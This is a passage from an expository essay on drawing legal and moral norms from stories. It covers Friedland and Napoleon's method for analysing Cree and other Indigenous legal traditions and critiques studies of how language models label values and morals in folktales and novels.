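Students found the decision hard to identify. They often wrote down every choice the characters made, including ones that made the problem worse. Only the choice that resolves the problem belongs on the form, so the form is more selective than Quixote, which rewarded any event that advanced the plot.

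The answer still depends on which problem the reader picks. If the problem in the Khoekhoe story is Jackal's hunger, he resolves it by stealing the fish. If the problem is the theft, nobody resolves it, and the story contains no decision to learn from.

Stories often leave out the reason for a decision. Friedland and Napoleon tell students to infer one, assuming that the storytellers were reasoning people with a reasonable legal order. This assumption discourages outsiders from dismissing an unfamiliar custom as irrational, but it also means that students will nearly always find a sensible principle, even in a story that people told mainly because it was funny.

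### Combining the stories

The students next sorted their findings under five headings: how people make legitimate decisions, how they respond to harm, what they owe one another, what they can expect from others, and any general principles behind the rest. They had to cite a source for every statement.

Under the first heading, Friedland combines *Mistacayawis* with two other stories. In *Indian Laws*, a man assaults someone, and his father publicly condemns the act and offers compensation. In *The Thunderwomen*, a man shoots his brother's wife with an arrow, and the brother makes a long journey to seek her family's forgiveness. She draws the principle that relatives of someone who has caused harm may act to repair it or to prevent more.

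A reader who knew only *Mistacayawis* might conclude that the Cree expected people to kill dangerous relatives. The other two stories do not include the killing, but in all three a relative takes responsibility. Looking for what several stories share in this way is better than counting events.

### What the elders changed

The students took their drafts to the communities and met people in groups when they could, so that the result would not depend on one elder's authority. They then revised the drafts into final statements of 30 to 70 pages.

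The partner community for the Cree work was the Aseniwuche Winewak Nation in western Alberta. When a researcher asked about published stories in which people kill wetikos, an elder who practises traditional medicine objected strongly. She said that only someone ignorant and without compassion would do that, and that people should try to heal the person because "these are our family members". She added that nobody recovers completely, so the community might have to watch the person for life.

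Friedland and Napoleon list healing as the preferred Cree response. They also list killing, which appears in published stories, as a historical response to extreme and continuing harm. It is unclear why the two differ. The norm may have changed, partly because the Canadian state made such killings a crime. Or the elder may have been describing an ideal, although another member of the community recalled that people had decided together to remove a woman who was becoming dangerous, so that she could be healed.

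The elder may also have been rejecting a rule or story from another community. *Mistacayawis* is from a published collection of Rock Cree narratives. Other stories in the summary are from Louis Bird, an elder who recorded them in Cree communities along Hudson Bay and James Bay, well over 1,000 kilometres from the Aseniwuche Winewak.

Because Friedland cites her sources, a reader can check how much the interviews added. The section of the Cree summary on decision-making lists seven principles about who decides and six steps for reaching a decision:

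| Sources cited | Who decides | Steps to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Both stories and interviews | 3 | 6 |
| Interviews only | 3 | 0 |
| Stories only | 1 | 0 |

The interviews supported nine of the ten principles that a reader could have found in the stories. The exception is the principle about relatives, which Friedland drew partly from *Mistacayawis*.

The three principles that came only from interviews concern less serious problems. Families set rules to keep people safe, and relatives and elders use persuasion in personal conflicts. In one case, elders confronted a man who was angry that somebody had fished on his trap line out of necessity, and settled the matter. In another, they urged a couple to stay together, but the couple separated anyway and people respected the decision. The stories, by contrast, are about cannibals, a murderous water serpent and a giant skunk. A learner that had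 only these texts could learn who should respond to extreme dangers, but not who should help with everyday conflicts. This difference fits Thompson's view that only striking episodes survive retelling.

The nine-out-of-ten agreement between stories and interviews is less impressive than it sounds, because the students who conducted the interviews had already read the stories and knew which principles they hoped to hear about. Friedland and Napoleon don't report how many draft principles the elders rejected. In a stronger test, one team would write principles from the stories, and another team that hadn't read the stories would interview the community.

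The project did find some evidence in people's conduct. In several Anishinabek stories, a group decides together how to deal with a serious harm. The researchers found the same procedure in an 1838 record about a man who had become extremely dangerous, and in a 2000 decision about whether a powwow would damage fragile bedrock. In Secwepemc stories, people confront a wrongdoer in public to establish the facts. In recent times, a Secwepemc community severely reprimanded a man at a public meeting for overhunting.

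These examples are good evidence that the norms are still in force, although the researchers chose them as illustrations and did not count cases in which people ignored the principle. The Secwepemc procedure is more informative than the Coast Salish duty to help people in need, which a learner could have guessed without reading the stories.

### Where people have used the results

By 2015, several groups were working out how to apply the research to child welfare, family law and criminal proceedings, and others were interested in using it to write constitutions. Friedland and Napoleon described this last phase of the method as unfinished. They reported that community members, lawyers and many judges had responded very positively, but they were assessing the response to their own work.

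A three-day workshop at Fort St. John, British Columbia, in 2011 began with academics, professionals and community members competing at making bannock, a kind of bread, which put the community members in charge. Small groups then analysed ten Cree and ten Dene stories, combined the principles they found, and wrote new stories that applied them to a current problem. The tribal chief thanked the organisers for reminding people of the value of their stories. Napoleon and Friedland noted that the new stories shared a core but varied with each group's knowledge, interests and internal politics. Nobody measured how often separate groups drew the same principle from the same story.

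*Reclaiming the Language of Law* (Friedland, 2016) describes work with the Aseniwuche Winewak on a criminal justice process based on the Cree principles, and analyses what community members thought of it. According to Legitimus, a research project on legal pluralism, the process was meant to encourage offenders to take responsibility and to support healing and safety. A thesis by Johanne Johnson applied Cree principles to an imaginary workplace dispute in the same community and compared the outcome with the one under Canadian employment law. Johnson thought the Cree approach might be better for the employee, the organisation and the community, but an imaginary case can't test that.

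The University of Saskatchewan reproduces part of the Cree summary on its website about Gladue principles, which require Canadian judges to consider an Indigenous offender's circumstances at sentencing. This makes the summary easier for lawyers to find, but doesn't show that a court has relied on it. In 2016, Napoleon and Friedland wrote that they had not yet seen judges use Indigenous oral histories in their reasoning, even though courts accepted them as evidence.

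### Objections to the method

People often ask Friedland and Napoleon whether methods from the common law, the English tradition of building law from court decisions, distort Indigenous law. They take the risk seriously but think that too much caution also distorts it, by leaving only vague talk about values and harmony. They point to Indigenous stories in which people learn from outsiders. In a Tagish story from the Yukon, told by the elder Angela Sidney, fish people rescue a drowning boy, and he comes home knowing how humans should treat fish. Friedland and Napoleon see their own use of law-school methods as a similar way of learning from outsiders.

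This is a good argument for trying the method, but it doesn't show that the legal headings fit. Students found much more material about responses to harm than about procedures or general principles, and some headings stayed empty. Friedland and Napoleon suggest that colonialism may have destroyed those parts of the law, that people may not explain them because they take them for granted, or that the researchers' expectations affected what they found. Some communities may also not divide law into these categories.

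Bracketing a story's supernatural elements could also remove part of a norm. Sidney ended the fish story by explaining that this is why children are told not to insult fish. A student who bracketed the fish people would lose the reason for the rule and perhaps the rule too. However, Friedland and Napoleon intend bracketing to be temporary, and the Cree summary treats medicine people's spiritual knowledge as a source of authority.

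Another worry is that the analysis takes a story out of its setting and reduces it to a rule. To limit this, the researchers add background on each society's history and political structure. They also argue that using a story to answer one question doesn't prevent people from using it for others. They point to *Delgamuukw*, a Canadian Supreme Court case that a legal digest lists under 31 subjects. *Indigenous Legal Research Methodology as Legal Practice* (2020) still aims to move beyond the adapted case brief. It discusses problems of translation and interpretation, and proposes research based on respect, relationships and reciprocity, including learning on the land.

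People also disagree about who may interpret the stories. Friedland compares the Cree summary to a legal memo, which gives a researcher's best understanding and binds nobody. Readers can follow the citations and argue for another interpretation. But people with more power in a community may still influence the result more. Some workshops therefore asked participants to imagine the characters with their genders switched, or to reconsider the principles from the point of view of the women in the stories.

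The researchers had reason to be careful about gender. In one community, two elders, both women, told a young man that elders would make a certain decision. He asked what role female elders would play, and they ignored the question, even when he repeated it. Friedland and Napoleon suspect the women heard him implying that elders were normally men, a reason that would not have appeared in a transcript.

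### Stories told to correct someone

A community can also use a story to enforce a norm that the story never mentions. Napoleon and Friedland describe a non-Indigenous school principal in a Cree community in northern Alberta whose behaviour worried people. Three elders came to a school board meeting, and each told a story about something they had seen or that had happened in the past. The principal thanked them politely and started to move on to the next item. A board member had to explain that the elders had just raised serious concerns about his conduct.

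The anthropologist Keith Basso described the same practice among the Western Apache of Arizona. A young woman had gone to a girl's puberty ceremony with her hair in pink plastic curlers, although women were expected to wear their hair loose. About two weeks later, at a family gathering, her grandmother told a story about an Apache policeman who behaved too much like a white man. The young woman understood that the story was meant for her, and she soon got up and left without a word.

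A learner with only the text of the policeman story could learn that the Apache disapproved of imitating white people, but not the rule about hair or that a grandmother could properly correct someone this way. To learn these, it would need to know who was listening and what that person had recently done, as with the Yoruba proverb about the needle. A record of those details would also show one person enforcing a rule and another accepting the criticism.

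The students' form has no space for recording why someone told a story on a particular day. Researchers could easily add one for stories they hear in person, but most published collections don't include this information.

Listeners also have to reason for themselves. Louis Bird interrupts his own stories to ask why something happened. After several hours of interviews, another Cree elder described a current problem in the community to Friedland and asked whether the law they had been discussing applied to it. To answer, she had to apply what she had heard. A language model could try to do the same, but an elder would have to tell it whether its answer was right.

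### Who may permit the use of stories

The students began with published stories partly because they didn't want to arrive with nothing and ask people to hand over their law. But a story's publication doesn't show that its tellers agreed to every later use. Napoleon and Friedland quote Borrows, who favours making Indigenous law more accessible but says this must respect each tradition's intellectual property.

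The project's reports put this into practice. The Indigenous Law Research Unit (2014), which Napoleon and Friedland led at the University of Victoria, states that the knowledge in the final report still belongs to the seven communities. The label on the Cree summary allows non-commercial uses such as research, study and public presentation, and anyone with other plans is asked to contact the unit. A company that wanted to train a commercial model on the summary would therefore need to ask first. Red Earth Cree Nation's *Nihyanan Oma Nehiyawak Ochi Mihkoskiwakak* (2024), a report on its legal traditions, belongs to the Nation, which gave Canada's justice department permission to publish it.

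Some communities want outsiders to read their stories. Aseniwuche Winewak Nation's *nehiyaw pimatisiwin* (2021), a statement of Cree principles and laws, opens with the elder Adelaide McDonald recalling that people from across the ocean thought the Cree knew nothing. She thought it would be good to write down the stories, teachings and principles and give them to such people. The Nation can decide to share its own members' knowledge, but presumably not the Rock Cree stories that the students read.

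## Language models that label values in folktales

Several teams have used word lists or language models to label values in folktales from dozens of countries at once. A program can label thousands of tales in a day, but the teams usually have nobody from those countries to correct the labels, whereas Friedland and Napoleon's students could ask community members to correct their readings. It therefore matters a lot what else the teams compare the labels with. Psychologists who scored tales by hand in the 1950s made such comparisons more carefully than some later teams have.

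### Scoring tales for ambition

The psychologist David McClelland wanted to know how strongly different societies encouraged achievement. He already had a method for scoring stories that individuals made up about pictures, based on how often the characters tried to do something well. In 1952 he and G. A. Friedman applied it to Coyote tales from eight Native American peoples. They compared the scores with separate ratings of how early and how strictly each people trained its children to be independent, which were drawn from ethnographers' reports. The two rankings agreed closely.

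Eight peoples is a very small sample. In 1958 Irvin Child, Thomas Storm and Joseph Veroff scored tales from several dozen societies and did not confirm the link with independence, but they found a weaker link with how hard adults pushed children to achieve. McClelland reported in *The Achieving Society* (1961) that societies with high-scoring tales were about twice as likely as the others to have full-time entrepreneurs.

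These checks were independent, since the evidence about children and entrepreneurs did not come from the tales. But the scorers recorded what Coyote was trying to do, not what the tellers thought of it, so an ambitious swindle could score as high as an ambitious hunt.

In the early 1960s Philip Stone and colleagues at Harvard automated the counting with the General Inquirer, a program that looked up each word of a text in a dictionary of categories and counted the words in each category. McClelland's group used it on tales from 44 societies and compared the counts with ethnographers' reports of how heavily people drank.

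### Word lists for 27 cultures

Winston Wu, Lu Wang and Rada Mihalcea used much the same technique in *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Human Values, Morals, and Biases in Folk Tales* (2023). They collected more than 1,900 tales in English from 27 cultures and counted words from published lists. One list came from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They found that Asian tales emphasized authority more, and that tales in general used more words for virtues than for vices.

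In *Probing Narrative Morals*, Mitran, Sophie Wu and Piper (2025) point out that the words that contributed most to the authority score included "father", "emperor" and "servant", which may only show that the tales contain such characters. A story in which a servant robs an emperor would score high for authority, even though the servant defies it.

Winston Wu and colleagues compared their results with two outside sources, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's survey of cultural values and the Global Gender Gap Report, which ranks countries by differences between men and women in areas such as education and pay. Neither source measures norms directly. Schwartz's respondents, for example, rated what mattered in their own lives. Having only 27 cultures is also a limitation, because a correlation then has to exceed about 0.38 to be significant at the 5 percent level, even if every culture is treated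 as independent of its neighbours.

### Comparing a sentence with a value

In *Cultural Value Resonance in Folktales* (2022), Noam Benkler and colleagues tried to identify values from passages rather than single words. Their program classifies a passage as positive, negative or neutral toward a stated value, a task they called "recognizing value resonance". They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to do this using the World Values Corpus, a set of hand-labelled text pairs.

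In an invented example, a word counter would find little of moral interest in "The ants made room for her at the fire", but a program that understood the sentence could match it with "People should take back those who have strayed". The program would have more trouble comparing "Jackal dropped the fish off the wagon one by one" with "Stealing is wrong". The sentence describes a violation, but whether the story is negative toward the value depends on how the teller treats Jackal, which the sentence doesn't show.

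In *Recognizing Value Resonance with Resonance-Tuned RoBERTa*, Benkler, Friedman and colleagues (2024) found that their trained model did better than GPT-3.5 and programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took this as evidence that the task needs its own model. That conclusion is probably out of date, because GPT-3.5 was weak by current standards. The comparison also measured only how well each program matched annotators' labels of text pairs, so it could not show whether the people who told a story hold the value a program finds in it.

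### GPT-4o as the reader

Mitran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 2,697 whole tales, all in English, from an open online collection covering 55 countries. For each tale, GPT-4o picked the main character and then answered 15 questions about that character's actions on a five-point scale, such as whether they involved "cheating or lying" or showed loyalty to a family member. It also rated how the story portrayed the character, from villain to hero. This last rating separates what a character does from how the story presents those actions, which neither Quixote nor the comic-strip classifier could do.

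To test the ratings, five North American undergraduates with training in literature answered the same questions for 50 tales. GPT-4o's correlation with the students' average was often higher than the typical correlation between two students. But an average is less noisy than one person's answers, so it is easier to agree with. If *r* is the typical correlation between two students, another student's expected correlation with the average of five is roughly:

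expected correlation = r√5 / √(1 + 4r)

For authority, *r* was 0.409, which gives 0.56. The same calculation for each set of questions gives a fairer comparison:

| Questions about | GPT-4o's correlation with the students' average | Expected for another student |
|---|---|---|
| Portrayal as hero or villain | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Care | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Loyalty | 0.56 | 0.65 |
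| Purity | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Authority | 0.32 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o was about as good as another student at recognising heroes and judging fairness, but clearly worse on authority and purity. Mitran and colleagues suspect that these two areas depend most on local codes, which are what a learner would most need the model to get right. In one tale, a spoiled princess banishes her parents, the king and queen, from the palace. GPT-4o gave her the lowest possible score for disrespecting authority, while the students' average was 3.2.

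The results differ from those of the word counts. GPT-4o rated 54.6 percent of main characters as positively portrayed and 26 percent as neutral, but the researchers found no general tendency for tales to show more virtue than vice. Asian tales still scored high on respect for authority, and so did Slavic tales. Tales that favoured authority also tended to favour care and fairness. African and Oceanic tales scored higher on several kinds of bad conduct.

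These results support few conclusions about Africans or Pacific Islanders, because the collection has only 76 African tales and 78 from Oceania, compared with 603 Germanic ones. Two-thirds of the variation between regions fell along a single dimension, which mostly separated good behaviour from bad. A few collectors who favoured trickster tales could produce such differences between regions. The researchers warn that the tales may not represent any one region.

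GPT-4o also scored the tales' moral content higher than the students did, by 0.35 points on average. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average excess for each moral foundation. This works if the excess is the same in every region, but with 50 tales from nine regions, each region has only five or six, too few to tell whether GPT-4o overrates moral content more for some regions than for others. The regional averages differ by less than a point on every measure, so even a modest regional bias could be mistaken for a cultural difference. The researchers did not compare the regional scores with surveys or observed conduct, so the five students' ratings were their only human standard.

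### Choosing the moral of a fable

A labeller should at least be able to tell what a story is about. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, tested this with 709 fables and short stories, most of them from Aesop and his Western imitators. For each one, a model had to pick the original moral from five options. The researchers designed each wrong answer to catch a particular shortcut:

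| Option | How the researchers made it | GPT-4o chose it | Llama 3.1 8B chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original moral | Took it from the author, a translator or a later editor | 84.0% | 34.0% |
| Similar characters | Took the moral of another fable with similar animals | 1.6% | 12.9% |
| Inserted traits | Added adjectives for this fable's characters to another fable's moral | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Traits only | Had GPT-4o write a moral from the characters' traits, without the story | 4.9% | 18.1% |
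| Opening only | Had GPT-4o write a moral from the first tenth of the story | 8.1% | 21.7% |

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 84.8 percent, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Almost every model's most common mistake was choosing the moral that fitted only the opening of the story. This would be a serious mistake with a tale such as *Little Red Riding Hood*, whose lesson depends on the ending.

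Scores fell when the researchers swapped the animals in the fables for similar ones, added stray adjectives, and put empty sentences such as "It is what it is" at the beginning and end. With all these changes, GPT-4o's score dropped from 84 to about 72 percent, partly because it sometimes chose a moral that matched the empty sentence. When the researchers asked whether each moral was true or false for its fable, GPT-4o was right 81 percent of the time. But four out of five of the morals were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 80 percent. Only about half of the morals that GPT-4o accepted were correct.

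The most worrying result for value learning came when the researchers replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o chose this answer 30 percent of the time, and no model did better. About a fifth of the wrong morals it picked were ones it had rejected as false in the other test. The models chose some lesson much more often than none, so they would probably have supplied one for a tale like Jackal's, which may have no lesson.

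In another test, the models chose between a fable's original moral and its opposite. GPT-4o was right 97.6 percent of the time with the fable and 89.8 percent of the time without it. It could manage without the fable because "Honesty is the best policy" sounds more like a moral than "Dishonesty is the best policy". A labeller that recognises respectable advice can therefore score well without using the stories, as can a learner that relies on P(norm) alone.

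All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models are much stronger and would very likely score higher, so the percentages are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The tests are still useful for checking a new labeller, but a higher score on Aesop would be hard to interpret because the fables and their morals are widely available online. Marcuzzo and colleagues expect that separating better reasoning from better memory will take considerable work.

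### Which models know a tradition

A reader who doesn't know the characters of a tradition may misjudge its stories. In *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) wrote 809 four-option multiple-choice questions about yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore, and tested 31 models on them. One question was about the day a yokai called Ippondatara is most likely to appear (December 20).

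Additional training on Japanese text often helped. One Japanese version of the small model Llama 3 8B scored 61 percent, up from 48 percent for the original. But another team's Japanese version of the similar Llama 3.1 8B gained less than two points. Among the larger models, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B scored 64 percent, slightly more than either of the Japanese models built on Llama 3.1 70B. So training on local text helps some small models a good deal, but a large general model may already have learned much of the same material.

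One of the large Japanese models did worst on yokai from Okinawa, which was a separate kingdom for centuries. It scored 40 percent on those questions and about 62 percent overall. Japanese training text that came mostly from the main islands could explain the gap, but there were only 15 Okinawan questions, and the model would score that low by chance perhaps one time in twelve.

Tsutsumi and Jinnai deliberately tested facts and left out values and opinions. A model could know when every yokai appears without knowing whether parents use one to frighten children away from a river. Their method of writing questions may also have removed relevant material. GPT-4o drafted the questions from Wikipedia articles with a content filter on, and the researchers suspect the filter is why so few contained anything offensive. Marcuzzo and colleagues similarly replaced morals that reflected outdated values.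 Both tests therefore have the same gap as the cleaned-up *Plotto*.

### One cheat and three labels

*The Wolf and the Crane*, a fable in *MORABLES*, is short enough to label by hand. A wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who will remove it. The crane believes him, puts her head in his mouth and pulls out the bone. When she asks for her reward, he calls her ungrateful, since she got her head back unharmed. The original moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

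Three simple labellers would disagree about it:

| Labeller | Evidence it would use | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Counts words | Nine positive words, including "help", "cure" and "trusting", and four negative ones, including "pain" and "ungrateful" | Values care and trust |
| Judges outcomes | The wolf loses the bone, keeps the reward and comes to no harm | Cheating pays |
| Judges the narrator's attitude | The moral puts the wolf among "the wicked" | Cheating is wrong |

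The word counter does worst because nobody in the fable uses a word such as "cheat" or "lie", and the only accusation of bad conduct comes from the cheat himself. The count uses an improvised word list and covers the English text without its moral.

The outcome label is accurate but limited. Michalopoulos and Xue's trickster score is based on this kind of label. The attitude label comes closest to a norm, but it depends heavily on one line, the moral. Without that line, a labeller would have to notice that the wolf's excuse is outrageous and that listeners were presumably meant to notice this too. Even the moral is advice for the crane, not to expect payment from the wicked, which isn't quite the same as a rule that wolves should keep their promises.

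Together, the outcome and attitude labels could separate warnings about successful cheats from stories that celebrate their success, which the trickster score can't do. A current language model could apply both labels to a large collection, provided the collectors kept the tellers' comments.

### The tale, the translator or the model

Every label depends on the tale, the person who translated it into English and the model that labels it. Researchers can estimate how much each affects the labels by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

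Researchers could label several translations of the same tale to see what the translator contributes. Replacing "solemn promises" with "sweet talk" in *The Wolf and the Crane* would lower the positive word count and make the narrator sound more suspicious of the wolf, but would not change the outcome. Mitran and colleagues argue that translation mostly affects style and would be unlikely to shift a character's morals consistently. This seems reasonable for what characters do, but less convincing for how the story portrays them, because a narrator's attitude is largely a matter of style. Editors have also added lessons. According to Marcuzzo and colleagues, Aesop's *The Wolf and the Raven* had no moral until Roger L'Estrange gave it one in his 1692 translation. A model that picks this moral is scored as fully correct, even though the moral is the opinion of a seventeenth-century English translator.

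Researchers could test how much the model itself contributes to the labels by removing the tale, as in the test with opposite morals, or by giving the same tale to different models. On the students' 50 tales, Google's Gemma 2 exaggerated the moral content by 0.94 points and GPT-4o by 0.35, so switching models would shift the uncorrected scores by more than half a point. Agreement between models would be only weak evidence that the labels are right, because the models are trained on much of the same text. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found that morals written by models varied less across languages than morals written by people.

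A correct label can also leave out what is specific to a culture. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) pairs the Arabic proverb "He who does not know a falcon will roast it" with the English "You never miss the water till the well runs dry". Both are about appreciating what is valuable, and a labeller would reasonably put them in the same category. But the Arabic proverb is about a person too ignorant to recognise a bird that brings its owner prestige, while the English one is about running out of water, which can happen to anyone.

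The researchers had four models write about 13,000 short stories from such proverbs, prompting them either in the proverb's own language or through a translation. The general lesson mostly stayed the same across languages, but the characters who acted and held power often changed. The researchers checked whether the lesson stayed the same by comparing the overall meaning of two stories, which would have missed these changes. When a norm is about who must obey whom, who acts and holds power could be the most important part of the story.

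## The morals that readers and models draw from the same story

Using a program to label each tale with one moral assumes that any competent reader would find that moral in the text. If the moral depends mainly on the reader, the program's labels may not match what community members take from the tale. In April 2026, Wu and Piper tested this assumption by asking people and language models to state the moral of the same stories in 14 languages.

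The stories were summaries of novels, such as *The Woman in the Dunes* from Japan and *Time for the Stars* from the United States. The study can show how much the moral drawn from a story varies with the reader, but not what any community's folklore teaches, because the stories were not traditional tales.

### Fourteen novels in fourteen languages

Wu and Piper took one novel from each of 14 languages and machine-translated its summary into the other 13, which made 196 versions. For each version, three fluent speakers living in a matching country each wrote the moral in one sentence, making 588 morals in total. Seven models also wrote one moral for each version.

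To compare two morals, the researchers used programs that turn a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two identical sentences score 1. These are the average scores for pairs of morals about the same novel:

| Pair of morals | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
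| Gemini 2.5 and itself, different languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o and itself, different languages | 0.68 |

Sharing a language added about 0.011 to the similarity between the morals two people drew from the same story. This effect was statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.005) but not in another with nearly the same estimate (p = 0.054). Either way, it is very small compared with the variation between pairs of readers, which had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

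Readers drew different morals from a Dutch detective novel, though a Czech reader and a Japanese reader both concluded that even experienced people make mistakes. A German reader thought that there is bad in everyone, an English-speaking reader advised trusting your gut, and a Korean reader wrote, "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy." The word "justice" appears in nearly all of GPT-4o's 14 morals for the novel, but in only one of the 14 human morals that the paper prints beside them.

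### Why sharing a language added so little

One explanation is that people in these countries read stories in much the same way. A follow-up survey partly supports this. Wu and Piper showed readers pairs of morals and asked which better captured a story's lesson. Readers strongly preferred morals written for that story over morals written for another one, but only slightly preferred those from their own culture. But the participants were all online survey workers, who may be more alike than the general populations of their countries.

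Three readers per version may also be too few to show a difference. If 30 percent of a community would draw a certain moral, the chance that none of three readers mentions it is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. With ten readers, it would be about 3 percent. So the study can't show how Hungarians read a particular novel.

The average effect can be estimated more precisely because it draws on thousands of pairs. In the analysis with the smaller p-value, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.003 to 0.018, so a large average effect is unlikely. But an average over 14 novels could still hide a large disagreement about one of them, for instance about whether a daughter may leave home against her parents' wishes.

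Language is also a poor stand-in for community. In survey data used by Eriksson and colleagues, people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire but differed in which everyday acts they found appropriate. None of the four models the researchers tested reproduced that difference, in either English or Arabic. The survey is strong evidence that norms differ between societies, even if the morals readers draw from novels hardly differ.

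### What the models left out

For most of the models, the morals varied much less across languages than they did for people. This is partly because each human pair compares two different people, while each model pair compares one model with itself. A single person who wrote 14 morals for the same novel would presumably repeat herself too. But a learner that relied on one model would still get only one reader's opinion, however many languages it used.

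The lack of variation is more surprising because the researchers told each model to imagine being a native speaker who had grown up in the country, and to use ideas that would feel familiar there. When they wrote the prompt in the local language, GPT-4o's morals became even more alike, while Gemini's became more varied.

GPT-4o's morals were also closer to people's morals than those were to one another. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o reads more like a person than people do. Suppose that every human moral combines a part that all readers share with a part of the reader's own. The shared part alone would then have a similarity to each reader's moral of about:

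√0.43 ≈ 0.66

GPT-4o's 0.47 is well short of that, but a reader who mostly leaves out personal reactions can easily beat the human score of 0.43.

Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including morals from their own culture. They may simply have liked fuller sentences, since Marcuzzo and colleagues noticed that people rating the morals of fables favoured more detailed versions. If each rater prefers the safe, general moral, developers who train models on human ratings would remove the unusual morals that people write themselves.

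To see which values the morals expressed, Wu and Piper had GPT-4o label them with Schwartz's ten basic values. A moral could have several labels or none. These are some of the results:

| Value | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals | Human morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 44.9% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| Self-direction | 42.9% | 33.2% | 16.2% |
| Benevolence | 33.2% | 26.5% | 12.9% |
| Hedonism | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
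| Power | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9 percent of the human morals, compared with 2.6 percent of the models' morals. This is probably because people often wrote observations about life. "Even an old hand can make a mistake" is a reasonable moral for a detective story, but it is hard to say which value it expresses. A learner that sorted morals by value would have to discard such answers, along with many proverbs, or force them into a category.

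These percentages depend heavily on the labeller. Gemini found security in 65 percent of the human morals, almost four times as many as GPT-4o did. In both sets of labels, the models' morals expressed the common values more often than people's did, and power and hedonism less often. GPT-4o's labels provide little evidence about rare values, since 1.5 percent of GPT-4o's own 196 morals is only three morals. The prompt may also have caused some of the narrowing, because it specified values "widely accepted in your culture" and the instructions to people did not.

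Wu and Piper also replaced about 12 percent of the human morals because they were so similar to model output that the participants had probably used AI. This was a sensible precaution, since participants in online studies do use chatbots. But a person could easily have written one of the discarded morals, that letting go of someone you love can be the greatest act of love. Removing human morals that resemble GPT-4o's also tends to widen the measured gap between people and the model. The researchers got much the same results when they repeated the similarity analyses with the discarded morals included, so the removal does not explain the gap.

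The models are a larger limitation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and five of the seven were fairly small open models. Current models are much more capable, but that doesn't guarantee more variety. In Eriksson and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 showed 49 percent of the real variation between societies, and the later GPT-5.4 showed 43 percent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the value profiles of most frontier models sat at the edge of the human range that people most approve of. If that also affects how models read stories, the morals they draw will lean toward professed ideals.

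### Reasoning from a familiar story

Wu and Piper's readers had no particular reason to connect the novels with stories they already knew. Culture may matter more when a situation reminds people of a tale they grew up with. Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making* (2009) with 364 Iranians, mostly teenagers and young students, and 48 American undergraduates.

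The researchers first asked 199 other Iranians to list moral stories, and chose a popular legend about the champion wrestler Pourya Vali. Before a match, he overhears his young opponent's mother praying that her son will win, so that he can buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali is undefeated, but he deliberately loses the match.

The participants did not read this legend. Each of them read one of four new dilemmas based on it and decided whether the athlete, called Ali in the Iranian versions, should win or lose. The American versions used more familiar names, places and sports. The table gives the share in each group who said that he should lose:

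| How the dilemma differed from the legend | Iranians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Surface only: the sport is ping-pong, and the son needs the prize to get married | 83% | 7% |
| Structure only: the sport is still wrestling, but the mother wants expensive clothes | 65% | 0% |
| Both: the sport is ping-pong, and the mother wants expensive clothes | 82% | 0% |
| Roles reversed: Ali is the challenger, and the champion's mother prays | 68% | 0% |

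Dehghani and colleagues attribute the results to reasoning by analogy, in which people recall a familiar story, match its parts to the new situation and carry over its conclusion. Changing the sport doesn't affect the match, but the match is worse if the mother wants clothes for her son instead of a home. Many of the Iranians thought of the legend, including 66 percent of those who read the surface-only version. Those who chose to lose mentioned similarities in the two stories' structure more often than similarities in their details.

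The third row doesn't fit this account very well. Its motive is as weak as the second row's, so fewer people should have chosen to lose than in the first, yet almost as many did. The researchers found that this version reminded more people of other stories, some of which also praise sacrifice. That may be the reason, but it is an explanation after the fact. Perhaps the wrestling version was so close to the legend that people noticed what was missing, while fewer people compared the ping-pong version with the legend.

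The gap between the two countries is huge, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of stories than the smaller differences among the Iranians, because Iranians and Americans differ in many ways besides knowing the legend of Pourya Vali. The researchers suggest, for example, that the Americans may have treated the rules of the game as almost sacred. To isolate the legend's effect, the researchers would have needed Iranians who had never heard it.

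The second experiment used the more recent story of Hossein, a boy who died stopping an Iraqi tank by jumping under it with a grenade. His picture is on an Iranian banknote. When the researchers moved the dilemma to the war in Bosnia and replaced the tanks with buses full of soldiers, 93 percent of the Iranians thought of Hossein. But only 50 percent said the boy in the dilemma should sacrifice himself, compared with 33 percent of the Americans.

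These results are mixed for value learning. A learner that knew the wrestler's legend would have correctly predicted what most Iranians thought Ali should do, even in an unfamiliar sport. But one that knew Hossein's story, which participants recalled more often, would have been right about only half of them. Dying is a much greater sacrifice than losing a match, and a community can honour a hero without expecting everyone to copy him. Both experiments measured what people said a character should do, not what they would do themselves.

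### One proverb in several languages

Dehghani and colleagues conclude that people in different cultures may reason about morality in the same way and still reach different judgements, because they know different stories. If so, it matters whether models keep the details of those stories or only their general lessons. Alshaalan and colleagues' proverb experiment used small open models and 15 languages, and different models wrote very similar stories, with similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.88.

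Prompted in English with the proverb "More haste, less speed", a model wrote a cautionary story about a woman who rushes to a job interview, forgets her résumé and arrives exhausted. Given the Italian equivalent, it wrote an encouraging story with the same lesson, about a café worker who succeeds by staying calm.

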